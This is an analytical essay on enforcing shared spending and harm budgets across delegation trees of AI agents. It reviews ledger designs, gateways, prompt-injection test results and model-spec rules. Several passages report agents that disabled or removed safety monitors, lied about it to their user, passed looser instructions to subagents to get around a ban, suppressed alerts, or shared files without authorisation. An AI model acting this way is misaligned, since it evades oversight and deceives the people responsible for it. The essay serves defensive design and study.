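*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) presents a Rust library of this kind and collects 63 confirmed incidents of the problem it addresses, overspending by AI agents. The incidents date from 2023 to 2026 and come from public reports about 21 frameworks for building agents. Eleven of them involve the race between agents that a parent has started at once. Because Khan searched for overspending, the collection shows that the problem recurs in independent projects but not how common it is.

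Khan also reproduced the race in an experiment, in which a Python program with an unprotected shared budget overspent in all 30 runs. Three more careful versions, including a Python counter with a proper lock, did not overspend in any of their 30 runs. The equivalent faulty code in Rust did not compile.

Khan wrote the faulty program to contain the race, so the result doesn't show how often programmers make the mistake. It does suggest that overspending can be routine once the mistake is in the code. The lock worked as well as Rust did, and for a single agent a four-line Python counter was enough. Rust also protects against a programmer forgetting the lock, but for now that helps few people, since none of the 21 frameworks uses Rust.

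### The price of caution

All three methods work only if the software can determine what an act may cost before it happens. The price of a chair is known in advance, but the cost of a call to an AI model depends on how long the answer turns out to be. The software therefore has to set aside the estimated maximum and return what is left over when the call ends.

Khan's default method sets aside four to six times the real cost. By Khan's figures, a service with 1,000 sessions a day at an average of 50 cents each would set aside $3,000 a day to spend $500. A method that adjusts its estimates as it goes lowered the median amount set aside to 2.11 times the real cost. Counting the tokens exactly brought it close to the real cost but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

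Reserving more than each call will cost mostly slows parallel agents down. If a budget of $500 has to cover calls that cost $10 but reserve $50, only ten calls can run at once, although the money would pay for 50. The surplus returns as calls finish, so the other agents can go ahead later. But the company cannot spend the whole budget, because once $40 is left, the software will refuse a $10 call that has to reserve $50.

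Even a generous reservation cannot guarantee that a call stays within budget if the model reasons at length before answering, because the provider may charge for hidden reasoning that the usual cap on answer length does not cover. Khan says that for these models the library can only back up the provider's own controls.

### When a payment finishes late

When agents run on different computers and pay through an internet service, messages can get lost, and an agent may not know whether its payment went through. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows that under these conditions a system can overspend even if it divides the budget perfectly.

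In the example, a user authorises two payments, and the lead agent gives one each to workers A and B. The table compares two systems. If they get no reply, one returns the money and the other keeps it set aside.

| What happens | If the system refunds after a timeout | If the budget stays set aside |
|---|---|---|
| B makes its payment. | One payment made | One payment made |
| A sends a payment request, and the reply gets lost. | A's payment is uncertain | A's payment is uncertain |
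| The controlling program stops waiting for A. | It returns A's payment to the parent | It keeps A's payment set aside |
| B asks to make another payment. | B receives the returned allowance and pays | The system refuses |
| A's original request goes through. | Three payments made | Two payments made |

Each decision in the middle column looks reasonable given the information available to the program that makes it. Waiting longer does not solve the problem, because the sender still cannot tell a lost request from a lost reply. Payment services often let customers attach a unique key to a request so that sending it twice results in one charge, but that does not help here because A's payment and B's second payment are different payments with different keys.

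Zhu and Wang propose treating an uncertain payment as spent until someone proves otherwise. Before an agent sends a request, its ledger deducts the maximum possible charge from the available budget and saves that record to disk so that it survives a crash. The ledger then moves the money into "quarantine" before the request goes out, and never releases it just because time has passed.

If the ledger receives an authenticated receipt, it charges the actual cost and returns the remainder to the budget. If it receives proof that the payment did not happen and cannot happen later, it returns the full amount. Without either, the money stays in quarantine or an administrator permanently writes it off.

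The proof that a payment can never happen comes from a gateway, a checkpoint that every payment must pass through. The gateway first installs a "fence", a rule to refuse the old request if it arrives late, and then certifies that it never accepted the request. If the gateway has already accepted the request, the fence cannot recall it, so the money stays in quarantine until the result is known.

At every moment the following sum holds for each grant, the budget that a user issues at the top of a tree:

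available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + spent + written off = issued.

"In transit" means money on its way from one agent to another, which neither can spend until one side of the transfer is final. The equation keeps the company's records consistent, but consistent records can still be wrong. Actual spending stays within the budget only if each real payment also matches exactly one entry in the ledger, and Zhu and Wang prove this separately.

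The proofs rest on nine assumptions, several of which are demanding. Agents must have no way to pay except through the gateway, so a subagent with the company's credit card number breaks the guarantee. The gateway must be able to cap each charge at the reserved maximum and detect repeated requests. Receipt issuers must never sign two contradictory receipts. The system must also detect when two differently worded requests are for the same payment.

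Many services will not meet all of these conditions. If a service issues receipts but provides no way to check whether an unconfirmed payment went through, spending stays within the limit, but some of the budget may be locked up forever. If the only evidence of spending is an agent's own report, the ledger can balance while real spending exceeds the limit.

Zhu and Wang tested the design by having software examine all 16,592 reachable states of a small model with two units of budget. The software found no violation, but when they allowed refunds after timeouts, it found a failure within a few steps. They also built a small prototype and ran ten tests on it, killing its processes nine times, and the budget held every time. These tests ran on one computer with no AI model and no real payment company, and the prototype did not transfer budget between databases. Together, the results are good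 evidence that the design is coherent, but weaker evidence that a company could run it.

### A helper with two parents

The inductive proof assumed that each agent gets its budget from one parent, but agents do not always form a tree. Two subagents may hand their results to the same reviewer. If the reviewer can then spend the sum of what the two have left, its budget comes from two parents and the proof no longer applies.

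A reviewer can safely add two agents' remaining budgets only if no money is counted in both. Suppose the lead agent has $50 in reserve and tells both subagents that they may draw on it. If each reports $50 to the reviewer and the reviewer adds the reports, it will count $100 when only $50 exists. Zhu and Wang therefore trace each unit of budget to its source. A reviewer may combine two budgets only if they have no unit in common, and the combined budget replaces both originals. An agent that depends on another agent's work does not gain the right to spend that agent's budget.

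### What agents can spend when they lose contact

Zhu and Wang prove that no design for enforcing a shared budget can let every agent keep working when the network fails and still keep the whole budget available to all of them. Suppose one unassigned payment remains in the budget and the network fails between agents P and Q. Each agent knows about the remaining payment but not what the other does next.

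If only one of P and Q wants to pay, a system that keeps working for everyone has to let that agent pay. If both want to pay, P cannot tell this apart from the case where only P does, so P pays, and Q pays for the same reason. They have then made two payments with an allowance for one. Deciding at random does not help, since both could still decide to pay.

A company therefore has to choose what happens during a failure. With a locked counter, agents that cannot reach it must stop, even if most of the budget is left. With escrow, each agent can keep spending its own share, but nobody can use the unassigned remainder. If the purchasing company gives five subagents $60 each and keeps $200 in common, the subagents can spend up to $300 in total while cut off, but none of the $200. Giving out more money in advance keeps agents working for longer but leaves more of it with agents that may not need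 it. Zhu and Wang suggest dividing the budget according to expected demand and moving money before a planned disconnection.

### Inherited spending and banned combinations

Companies may want to limit more than spending. An agent that can read confidential files and send email can leak a file without breaking either permission. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a system meant to limit both the amount of damage agents can do and the combinations of actions they can take. A gateway outside the AI model checks every action, so a model that falls for a malicious instruction cannot bypass the check.

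Each subagent can use only the files, tools and kinds of data that both its parent's permissions and its own role allow. It also inherits its parent's ceilings, which it can lower but not raise, and the amount its parent has already used. Muruaga gives each resource a "blast radius" between 0 and 1, a measure of how much damage its misuse could do. An agent can reach a resource if it has permission and the resource's blast radius is no greater than the agent's ceiling minus the amount used.

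If the ceiling is 1 and the lead agent has used 0.4, it can still reach resources rated up to 0.6. A subagent starts with the same 0.4 already used, so the same limit applies to it. Muruaga proves that no agent can reach more than the agent that appointed it, however long the chain of delegation.

The theorem compares an agent with its parent, though, and does not cover the combined total for several children. Suppose the purchasing agent has spent $100 of its $500 and starts five subagents. Each inherits the $500 ceiling and the $100 already spent, so each has $400 left. None can spend more than the lead agent could, and the theorem holds for all five chains. Together, the lead agent and its subagents can spend $100 + 5 × $400 = $2,100.

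A conservation law avoids this because the lead agent has to divide its $400 among the five. Alternatively, the gateway could keep one running total for the whole tree and update it before every act. Muruaga's gateway tracks the budget for a session, meaning one task that a user starts, so a company could build it that way. But the theorem does not require siblings to share a total. Muruaga ran 99 delegation scenarios, all with the expected result, using chains of two to eight steps.

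The rule on combinations does count siblings together if they work in the same session. The gateway records the kinds of action the session's agents have taken and keeps a list of pairs that must not occur together. If reading a confidential file and sending a message outside the company form a banned pair, then once one agent has read such a file, the gateway blocks every agent in the session from sending an outside message. The list can also contain longer sequences, such as reading a file, copying it into a new document and sending that document to a colleague.

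Muruaga proves that the agents cannot bring about a forbidden outcome if every such outcome needs at least one pair on the list. To complete a pair, some agent would have to carry out the second act, and the gateway would refuse it because the first was already in the history. The guarantee holds only if the list is complete and the gateway handles one act at a time. If the gateway handled requests simultaneously, one subagent could ask to read the file while another asked to send a message, and the gateway could approve both before either appeared in the history, as in the race between the two $80 purchases.

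The quality of the list made a large difference in the tests. InjecAgent, a public collection of attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads, includes 544 attempts to steal data. All of them counted as successful with no defence, and none did with the full list. When Muruaga removed a single pair from the list, 39.9 percent succeeded again. Banning combinations was much less effective against attacks that need only one harmful act, 60.4 percent of which still got through.

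Muruaga then tested AI agents on office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, inserting the attacker's action directly, as if the attacker controlled the model. The system stopped all attempts to send data or money out, which had succeeded in 75 to 100 percent of cases without it, depending on the task. The success rate of destructive acts fell from 38.6 to 4.0 percent, and that of manipulation, such as creating false calendar entries, from 90.5 to 12.1 percent. Most of both reductions came from a different rule, which blocks acts unrelated to the user's stated task.

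This protection reduced the share of legitimate tasks the agents completed by 8.6 percentage points when the test simulated a person approving sensitive acts, and by 13.9 points when the system refused those acts. Muruaga also wrote the lists and designed the most determined attacks, so an outside attacker might find gaps that these tests missed.

One of Muruaga's own attacks succeeded when an agent read a file in one session and sent it out in another. The gateway allowed this because it keeps a separate history for each session. Muruaga's threat model excludes attackers who can work across sessions. A company could keep one history per user or per task, much as the cash-reporting rule counts a bank's domestic branches as one, but Muruaga leaves this to future work.

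Zhu and Wang's system has a similar gap because its guarantee applies to each grant separately. If a company accidentally issues two overlapping grants of $500 for the same purchase, the agents can spend $1,000 and both ledgers will balance. Limiting the total requires another budget that covers both grants, and somebody has to decide which grants belong under it.

### Do agent frameworks charge subagents to the parent?

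Total use by a parent agent and its subagents stays within the parent's limit only if the software counts the subagents' use against that limit. Ye and Tan compared eight widely used frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and the agent kits from OpenAI and Google. All eight could limit the number of steps an agent takes. Seven had a built-in limit on tokens, and LangGraph had a partial one. None required subagents' budgets to come out of the parent's.

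That comparison relies on documentation from 2025, and these products change often. It also records only whether a framework has a token limit, not whether a subagent's tokens count towards it. Ye and Tan were promoting their own solution, but Khan's collection supports their general point. Besides the 63 incidents, it contains 28 cases in which a framework's maintainers acknowledged a gap in its budget controls, and 14 requests for budget features that did not exist.

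Instead of relying on the framework, a company can send all its agents' calls to AI models through one proxy, a program that forwards requests and can count them. The LiteLLM software that Khan tested works this way. If the proxy applies one limit to an access key, every subagent that uses the key draws on the same budget, whichever agent started it. Unrelated agents that use the key also draw on that budget, and the proxy does not count purchases that agents make elsewhere.

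The company can also test its framework by giving a lead agent a $1 limit and a task that makes it start one subagent whose work costs $2. If the subagent finishes and the lead agent carries on, the framework is not charging the subagent's work to the lead agent's limit. If the framework passes, the company should repeat the test with ten subagents that each do 50 cents of work at the same time, because a framework can add up costs correctly when agents take turns but still let them overspend when they run at once.

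## Should a safety specification count all of an AI system's agents against one budget?

A company can make its software charge every subagent's spending to the agent that started it. If the company also wants proof that its AI system is safe, it has to write that rule into the safety specification, because a verifier checks the system only against the specification.

### Splitting the work should not raise the limit

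If the company can afford to lose $500, it doesn't matter whether one agent loses it or 31 agents together do. A limit per agent also lets the system it is meant to restrict set the total, since the system decides how many agents to start.

One test of a specification is to take everything the agents in a delegation tree did and reassign the acts among them, so that the same purchases appear under different agents. The verdict should stay the same. A limit of $500 per agent fails this test, because it allows six purchases of $500 by six agents but not by one. A limit on the total passes:

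Σ h_i ≤ B, added up over every agent i in the tree.

Here h_i is the harm that agent i does directly, in dollars or any other unit that adds up, and B is the budget.

Safety requires only part of this test. Suppose the company gives each of six agents a fixed share of $83. However they divide the work, they can spend at most $498 together, so the shares enforce the limit safely. But the shares fail the full test and define the limit poorly, because they block a single $400 purchase that the total would allow.

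Risk adds up in a similar way. Dalrymple and colleagues accept an upper limit on the probability of a violation as a safety guarantee. Suppose a verifier shows that each of 31 agents has at most a 1 percent chance of causing a serious accident. The chance that at least one of them does so could be as high as 31 percent, and is up to about 27 percent if their mistakes are independent. In general,

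P(at least one accident) ≤ p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n,

whether or not the mistakes are related. A company that accepts a 1 percent risk from the whole task can therefore divide that 1 percent among its agents like money, which gives each of the 31 about 0.03 percent. If it doesn't know how many agents will start, it can allow 0.5 percent for one, 0.25 percent for the next and so on, and the total will never exceed 1 percent. The tenth agent would get about 0.001 percent, and so small a risk would be very hard to prove for an agent built on a language model.

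If all 31 agents are copies that make the same mistake in the same situation, the chance of any accident falls to 1 percent, but the accident then happens 31 times. This would count as an improvement under a specification that limits only the chance of an accident, so the specification should also limit the total damage.

### What the verifier has to cover

To check a total for the whole tree, the verifier needs a world model that includes every agent in it. The model has to treat starting an agent as an action with consequences and track which agents are running and how much budget each has left.

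It also has to predict what those agents will do. The verifier could check all their policies together, but six agents with ten possible actions each have a million combinations at every step. The world model could instead assume that a subagent may do the worst its permissions allow. If a gateway enforces a subagent's $80 budget, the subagent can lose at most $80, whatever its policy is. This is much easier to prove, but it works best for harms that a gateway can measure before they happen. If the harm is a misleading email, assuming the worst may rule out every plan that lets a subagent send email.

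Agents can also start things that no framework records as subagents, such as a script that runs every night. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), OpenAI has found several times that its agents had switched off monitoring for software they launched, though the agents themselves were still monitored. OpenAI now plans to require a monitoring safety case, a reasoned argument backed by evidence, for every category of workload and to automatically shut down any that fall short. A spending limit can also miss software that an agent launches, so a specification should count whatever keeps running because of an agent's act, even if the framework does not classify it as an agent.

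Agents outside the tree are harder to cover. The purchasing agent could ask another department's agent to place an order for it. Telling agents to stay separate may not be enough, since OpenAI has recorded "unsanctioned file sharing" between collaborating agents in testing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unreleased OpenAI Astra model added terrifying rogue additional instructions to its remit*. No world model can include every outside agent's policy, but the specification can count anything outsiders do at the tree's request against the tree's budget, much as a bank adds up deposits that several people make on behalf of one customer. The company then has to record the tree's outgoing messages and close the channels it cannot record.

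### What a shared budget costs

If one of five subagents gets stuck in a loop and spends the whole $500 in an hour, the other four have to stop, although nothing is wrong with them. Separate limits would contain the fault. An attacker could also halt the entire task by taking over one subagent. The company can reduce the damage by capping each subagent at $150 within the shared total. One faulty subagent then leaves $350 for the rest, but a subagent with a legitimate $200 order has to ask for more.

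When unrelated tasks share a budget, one can use it up and block urgent work. If a company allows its agents 1,000 emails a day in total and a marketing agent sends them all by noon, the agent that warns customers about a product recall can't send any. A company that pools limits this way should reserve part of the budget for urgent tasks.

Counting need not be slow. Muruaga measured the gateway's full set of checks at 0.24 milliseconds or less in 99 percent of cases, on an idle machine and without network delays. The larger problem is that every agent depends on the gateway. Muruaga's design blocks every act if it cannot reach the store that keeps its records. Zhu and Wang proved that no design can keep every agent working through a network failure while leaving the whole budget available to all. A purchasing agent can wait, but for agents that balance a power grid, stopping all of them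 at once could be more dangerous than letting them exceed the budget.

A shared limit reduces privacy because enforcing it requires records that connect one act with another. For each act it permits, Muruaga's gateway stores the action, the principal and the details of the request in a tamper-evident log. Logging a single task this way is a modest intrusion, but logging a person's use across every task and product would create a record of everything that person's agents do. A counter that keeps only running totals would reveal much less, and it is enough for limits on money. Enforcing rules on banned combinations also requires a record of which kinds of act have already happened.

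A wide boundary can also penalize people for what strangers do. If an AI provider counted everyone on a university's network as one user, a student could lose access because of someone she had never met. She also couldn't plan around the limit, because she wouldn't know how much of it the others had used. McCormick objected to the Williams pill on similar grounds, saying that shareholders had to hold back because they could not tell whose shares a board would add to theirs.

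### Where the boundary could lie

Most of these drawbacks grow as the boundary widens, but a narrow boundary is easier to evade. The table compares six boundaries. A deployer is a company that runs an AI system for its staff or customers.

| Who shares the budget | What it catches | What slips past | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One instance | A single agent that malfunctions | The same work split among subagents | The software that runs the agent |
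| One session | Everything agents do in one task that a user starts | Work split between two tasks | A gateway that keeps the session's history |
| One delegation tree | Subagents at every level, even after the session ends | Processes that nobody recorded as part of the tree, and a second tree | The agent framework together with the gateway |
| One principal | All the trees that work for one person or company | Second accounts in other names, and agents with no known principal | A provider or seller that checks identity |
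| One deployer | All the agents a company runs, for any customer | Customers who also use another deployer | The deployer, with an auditor or regulator |
| All copies of a model | One fault that appears everywhere at once | The same act by a different model | The developer, for copies on its own servers |

The choice of unit can greatly change how much spending a limit allows. Suppose three customers of a shopping service each start two tasks, and every task grows into a tree of 31 agents. If a $500 limit applies to each instance, the 186 agents can spend $93,000. If it applies to each session or tree, they can spend $3,000, and if it applies to each customer, $1,500. If it applies to the deployer, all three customers share $500, which makes no sense when they are spending their own money.

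A deployer-wide limit makes more sense for harm to outsiders. If each customer's agents may send a hospital's website 1,000 requests a minute, the hospital suffers from the total, even if the customers are unrelated. The limit should therefore cover everything that could add to the same party's loss. A householder who could lose $500 needs one budget for everything that spends her money, and the hospital needs one for everything that reaches its server.

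Some products already count across the whole tree. OpenAI lets developers cap how many subagents are active at once, with a default of three. The cap includes every descendant but not the lead agent. OpenAI sets no fixed limit on the depth of the tree or the total number of subagents, so a run with the default cap could still start 100 subagents over its lifetime. ClickHouse's *Subagents*, the documentation for a database company's agent-building tool, lists limits that include a maximum depth of five steps below the first agent and 50 different subagents per run. A depth limit is weak by itself, because a tree in which every agent starts ten others has 111,110 subagents after five steps. Caps on the number of agents also don't limit harm directly, since one agent can do a lot of damage.

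Muruaga's gateway counts each session separately, so an attack split between two sessions got past it. Counting by principal would close that gap if the gateway can identify the principal.

### Presuming that related agents count as one

Any fixed boundary will sometimes group unrelated tasks together. Company and securities law often handles this by presuming that related parties count as one and letting them prove otherwise, as the UK's Takeover Code does for companies in the same group. A provider could do the same with AI agents.

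Whether the presumption is worthwhile depends on the cost of each error. Let p be the probability that two trees are parts of one plan, J the cost of joining them wrongly, and S the cost of separating them wrongly. Joining them is cheaper on average when

p × S > (1 − p) × J, which means p > J / (J + S).

If a wrongly blocked order costs $50 and a successful evasion costs $2,450, the provider should join the trees whenever the probability that they belong together is above 2 percent. Two trees that one customer starts within an hour, both to buy office chairs, probably pass that threshold, while two started by strangers in different countries do not.

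The provider can presume a shared budget or separate ones depending on how the agents are connected. Agents within one delegation tree should probably always share a budget, since the lead agent writes its subagents' instructions and could easily make them look independent. Different trees that work for one principal could share a budget until the principal shows that their tasks are separate. Trees with different principals could count separately unless something links them, such as a shared payment card or logged messages between them.

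Proof that agents are independent has to come from records they cannot write. In one case OpenAI disclosed, an agent removed a safety monitor during a software change, then denied it when its user asked directly. The CFTC's conditions for separate trading are a better model. They include restricted access to data, no shared decision-makers, and written procedures that an inspector can examine.

Speed is a serious difficulty. A task may last ten minutes, so proof of independence that takes two days comes too late to help the principal. Providers could approve separate budgets in advance, as the Takeover Panel advises investors before they buy. But if approval is automatic, a customer can describe one purchase as two projects and get two budgets. Someone therefore has to review the projects together, at least when the sums are large.

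Courts may need a similar rule. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, argues that the law should place duties on AI agents themselves, whether or not it also gives them rights. One of his reasons is that judges may need new doctrines for deciding when several instances of the same or similar models count as identical actors. He contrasts this approach with asking whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. If 31 agents each stay below a legal limit that they exceed together, the answer to that question depends on whether we imagine one human or 31. O'Keefe doesn't propose a test for identical actors. Similarity between models would be a bad test because it would treat strangers who bought the same product as one actor.

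### Limits that add, join or need independence

Spending, emails and computing time add up, so one total for all the agents makes sense. Muruaga's delegation budget also limits irreversible effects, which add up too. Its ceilings on delegation depth and data sensitivity limit quantities that don't add up. Ten agents that each read a file marked "confidential" have not usually read anything "secret", so the specification should compare the most sensitive file with the ceiling.

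The access rights of several agents combine as a union. If agent A can read the payroll and agent B can email people outside the company, neither can leak the payroll alone, but together they can. Let R_i be the set of things agent i may do, and let F be a forbidden combination, here reading the payroll and sending outside email. Checking each agent separately shows only whether any single R_i contains all of F. It is safer to check whether the union R_1 ∪ R_2 ∪ … ∪ R_n contains F. If one agent can already read the payroll, adding another that can only read the payroll leaves the union unchanged, but adding one that can only send outside email makes the union contain F.

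But useful teams often need such combinations. Agents that answer customers' complaints have to read customers' files and write to those customers, so a check on the union of rights would forbid the team from the start. Muruaga's gateway is less strict because it checks what the agents in a session have done and blocks only the act that would complete a banned pair. The user's declared task can also exempt a pair, if the exemption is in place before the session begins.

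How much the checks reduce an agent's performance depends heavily on the task. With a simulated person approving sensitive acts, an agent on Muruaga's full system completed 60 percent of messaging tasks, down from 73 percent without the system, but did equally well on travel tasks with or without it. These figures reflect all of the system's checks, so they don't isolate the effect of judging combinations. Two agents that cannot exchange information need no joint check, but given the file sharing that OpenAI recorded, the company should rely on a technical barrier between them rather than an instruction.

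Adding agents together makes a limit stricter because a limit sets a maximum. A rule that two reviewers must approve every payment above $10,000 sets a minimum, so each extra agent makes it easier to satisfy. An agent that can start its own reviewers could meet any required number. Software companies such as ClickHouse already suggest, on a small scale, having one agent produce work and another review it. ClickHouse's tool can also let an agent start copies of itself.

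OpenAI's two disclosed cases contain evidence for both sides. In one, an agent was told never to disable a safety monitor, but it passed the job to a subagent with the looser wording that monitoring should be "as appropriate". Both agents treated the looser wording as permission to remove the monitor, so the extra agent provided no check. In the other, a subagent at first agreed that safety alerts should stay on and warned against silencing them, but it suppressed them when the parent agent ordered it to. A second agent can therefore disagree, but that helps little if the agent under review can overrule it. Help Net Security does not report whether the subagents ran the same models as their parents, and two cases cannot show how often copies share a mistake.

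Before a company counts two instances as two reviewers, it could measure how often they make the same mistakes. It could show both of them 1,000 payments that they ought to reject. If each wrongly approves 100 and their errors are independent, they would both approve about 10 payments. If they both approve 70, the second catches only 30 of the 100 that the first lets through. The company might then count them as one reviewer and ask a person, or a model from another developer, for the second approval. People who trained at the same firm also share blind spots, so the company should give its human reviewers the same test.

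### What developers already tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document on how their models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the core of its document, the Model Spec, is a chain of command that gives each policy and instruction an authority level so that the model can settle conflicts between them. OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that a new note says GPT should not circumvent restrictions through delegation or indirect action.

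That note addresses the trick in Armstrong's grid world, where a robot builds a second robot to do what its own penalty discourages. A purchasing agent with a $500 limit for the whole task should not start a subagent to spend another $500. But if the company gives each agent its own $500 limit, six agents can spend $3,000 in total without circumventing any limit. The rule helps only after someone has decided who shares the limit.

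Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the revision also made controlling side effects a user-level principle, with clearer guidance on authorisation. Mowshowitz points out that it used to be a root-level rule, which only the Spec can set, whereas users can explicitly override user-level principles. He regrets the change, though he adds that, according to an AI model he consulted, it made no practical difference. Users should be able to raise a limit on their own spending, but not lift one that protects the hospital's server. Root-level rules, including those on breaking the law, still cover some harm to outsiders.

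*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, Anthropic) sorts agents by their role in a conversation. A Claude instance that directs subagents acts towards them as an operator (normally a business that builds on Claude) or a user (normally a person using that business's product). Whatever the subagents send back counts as information, not instructions. If a subagent returns the message "raise my budget to $900", the lead agent learns of the request but has no duty to grant it.

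The constitution also covers two Claude instances that negotiate for different people. Although they are copies, neither is the other's principal. This fits a separate budget for each principal much better than a single budget for all copies of a model. Askell and Carlsmith expect to add more detailed guidance on multi-agent systems.

Neither document can replace an enforced limit, because a model may not follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements about behaviour and found gaps of up to 20 percent in how consistently models followed their developers' specifications. Other AI models judged compliance, and developers have since replaced many of the tested models, so the figure may not describe current ones. But OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not fully reflect the October revision, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent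 at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

Outsiders may also struggle to learn whether a developer has tested a particular rule. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, gives the example of OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.3 Codex. The report covers isolated test environments and avoiding actions that destroy data, but does not clearly evaluate whether the model keeps within an agreed scope of autonomy. A company that wants to rely on the rule against delegation would need a test of that, such as giving the model a $500 limit, a $700 task and permission to start subagents.
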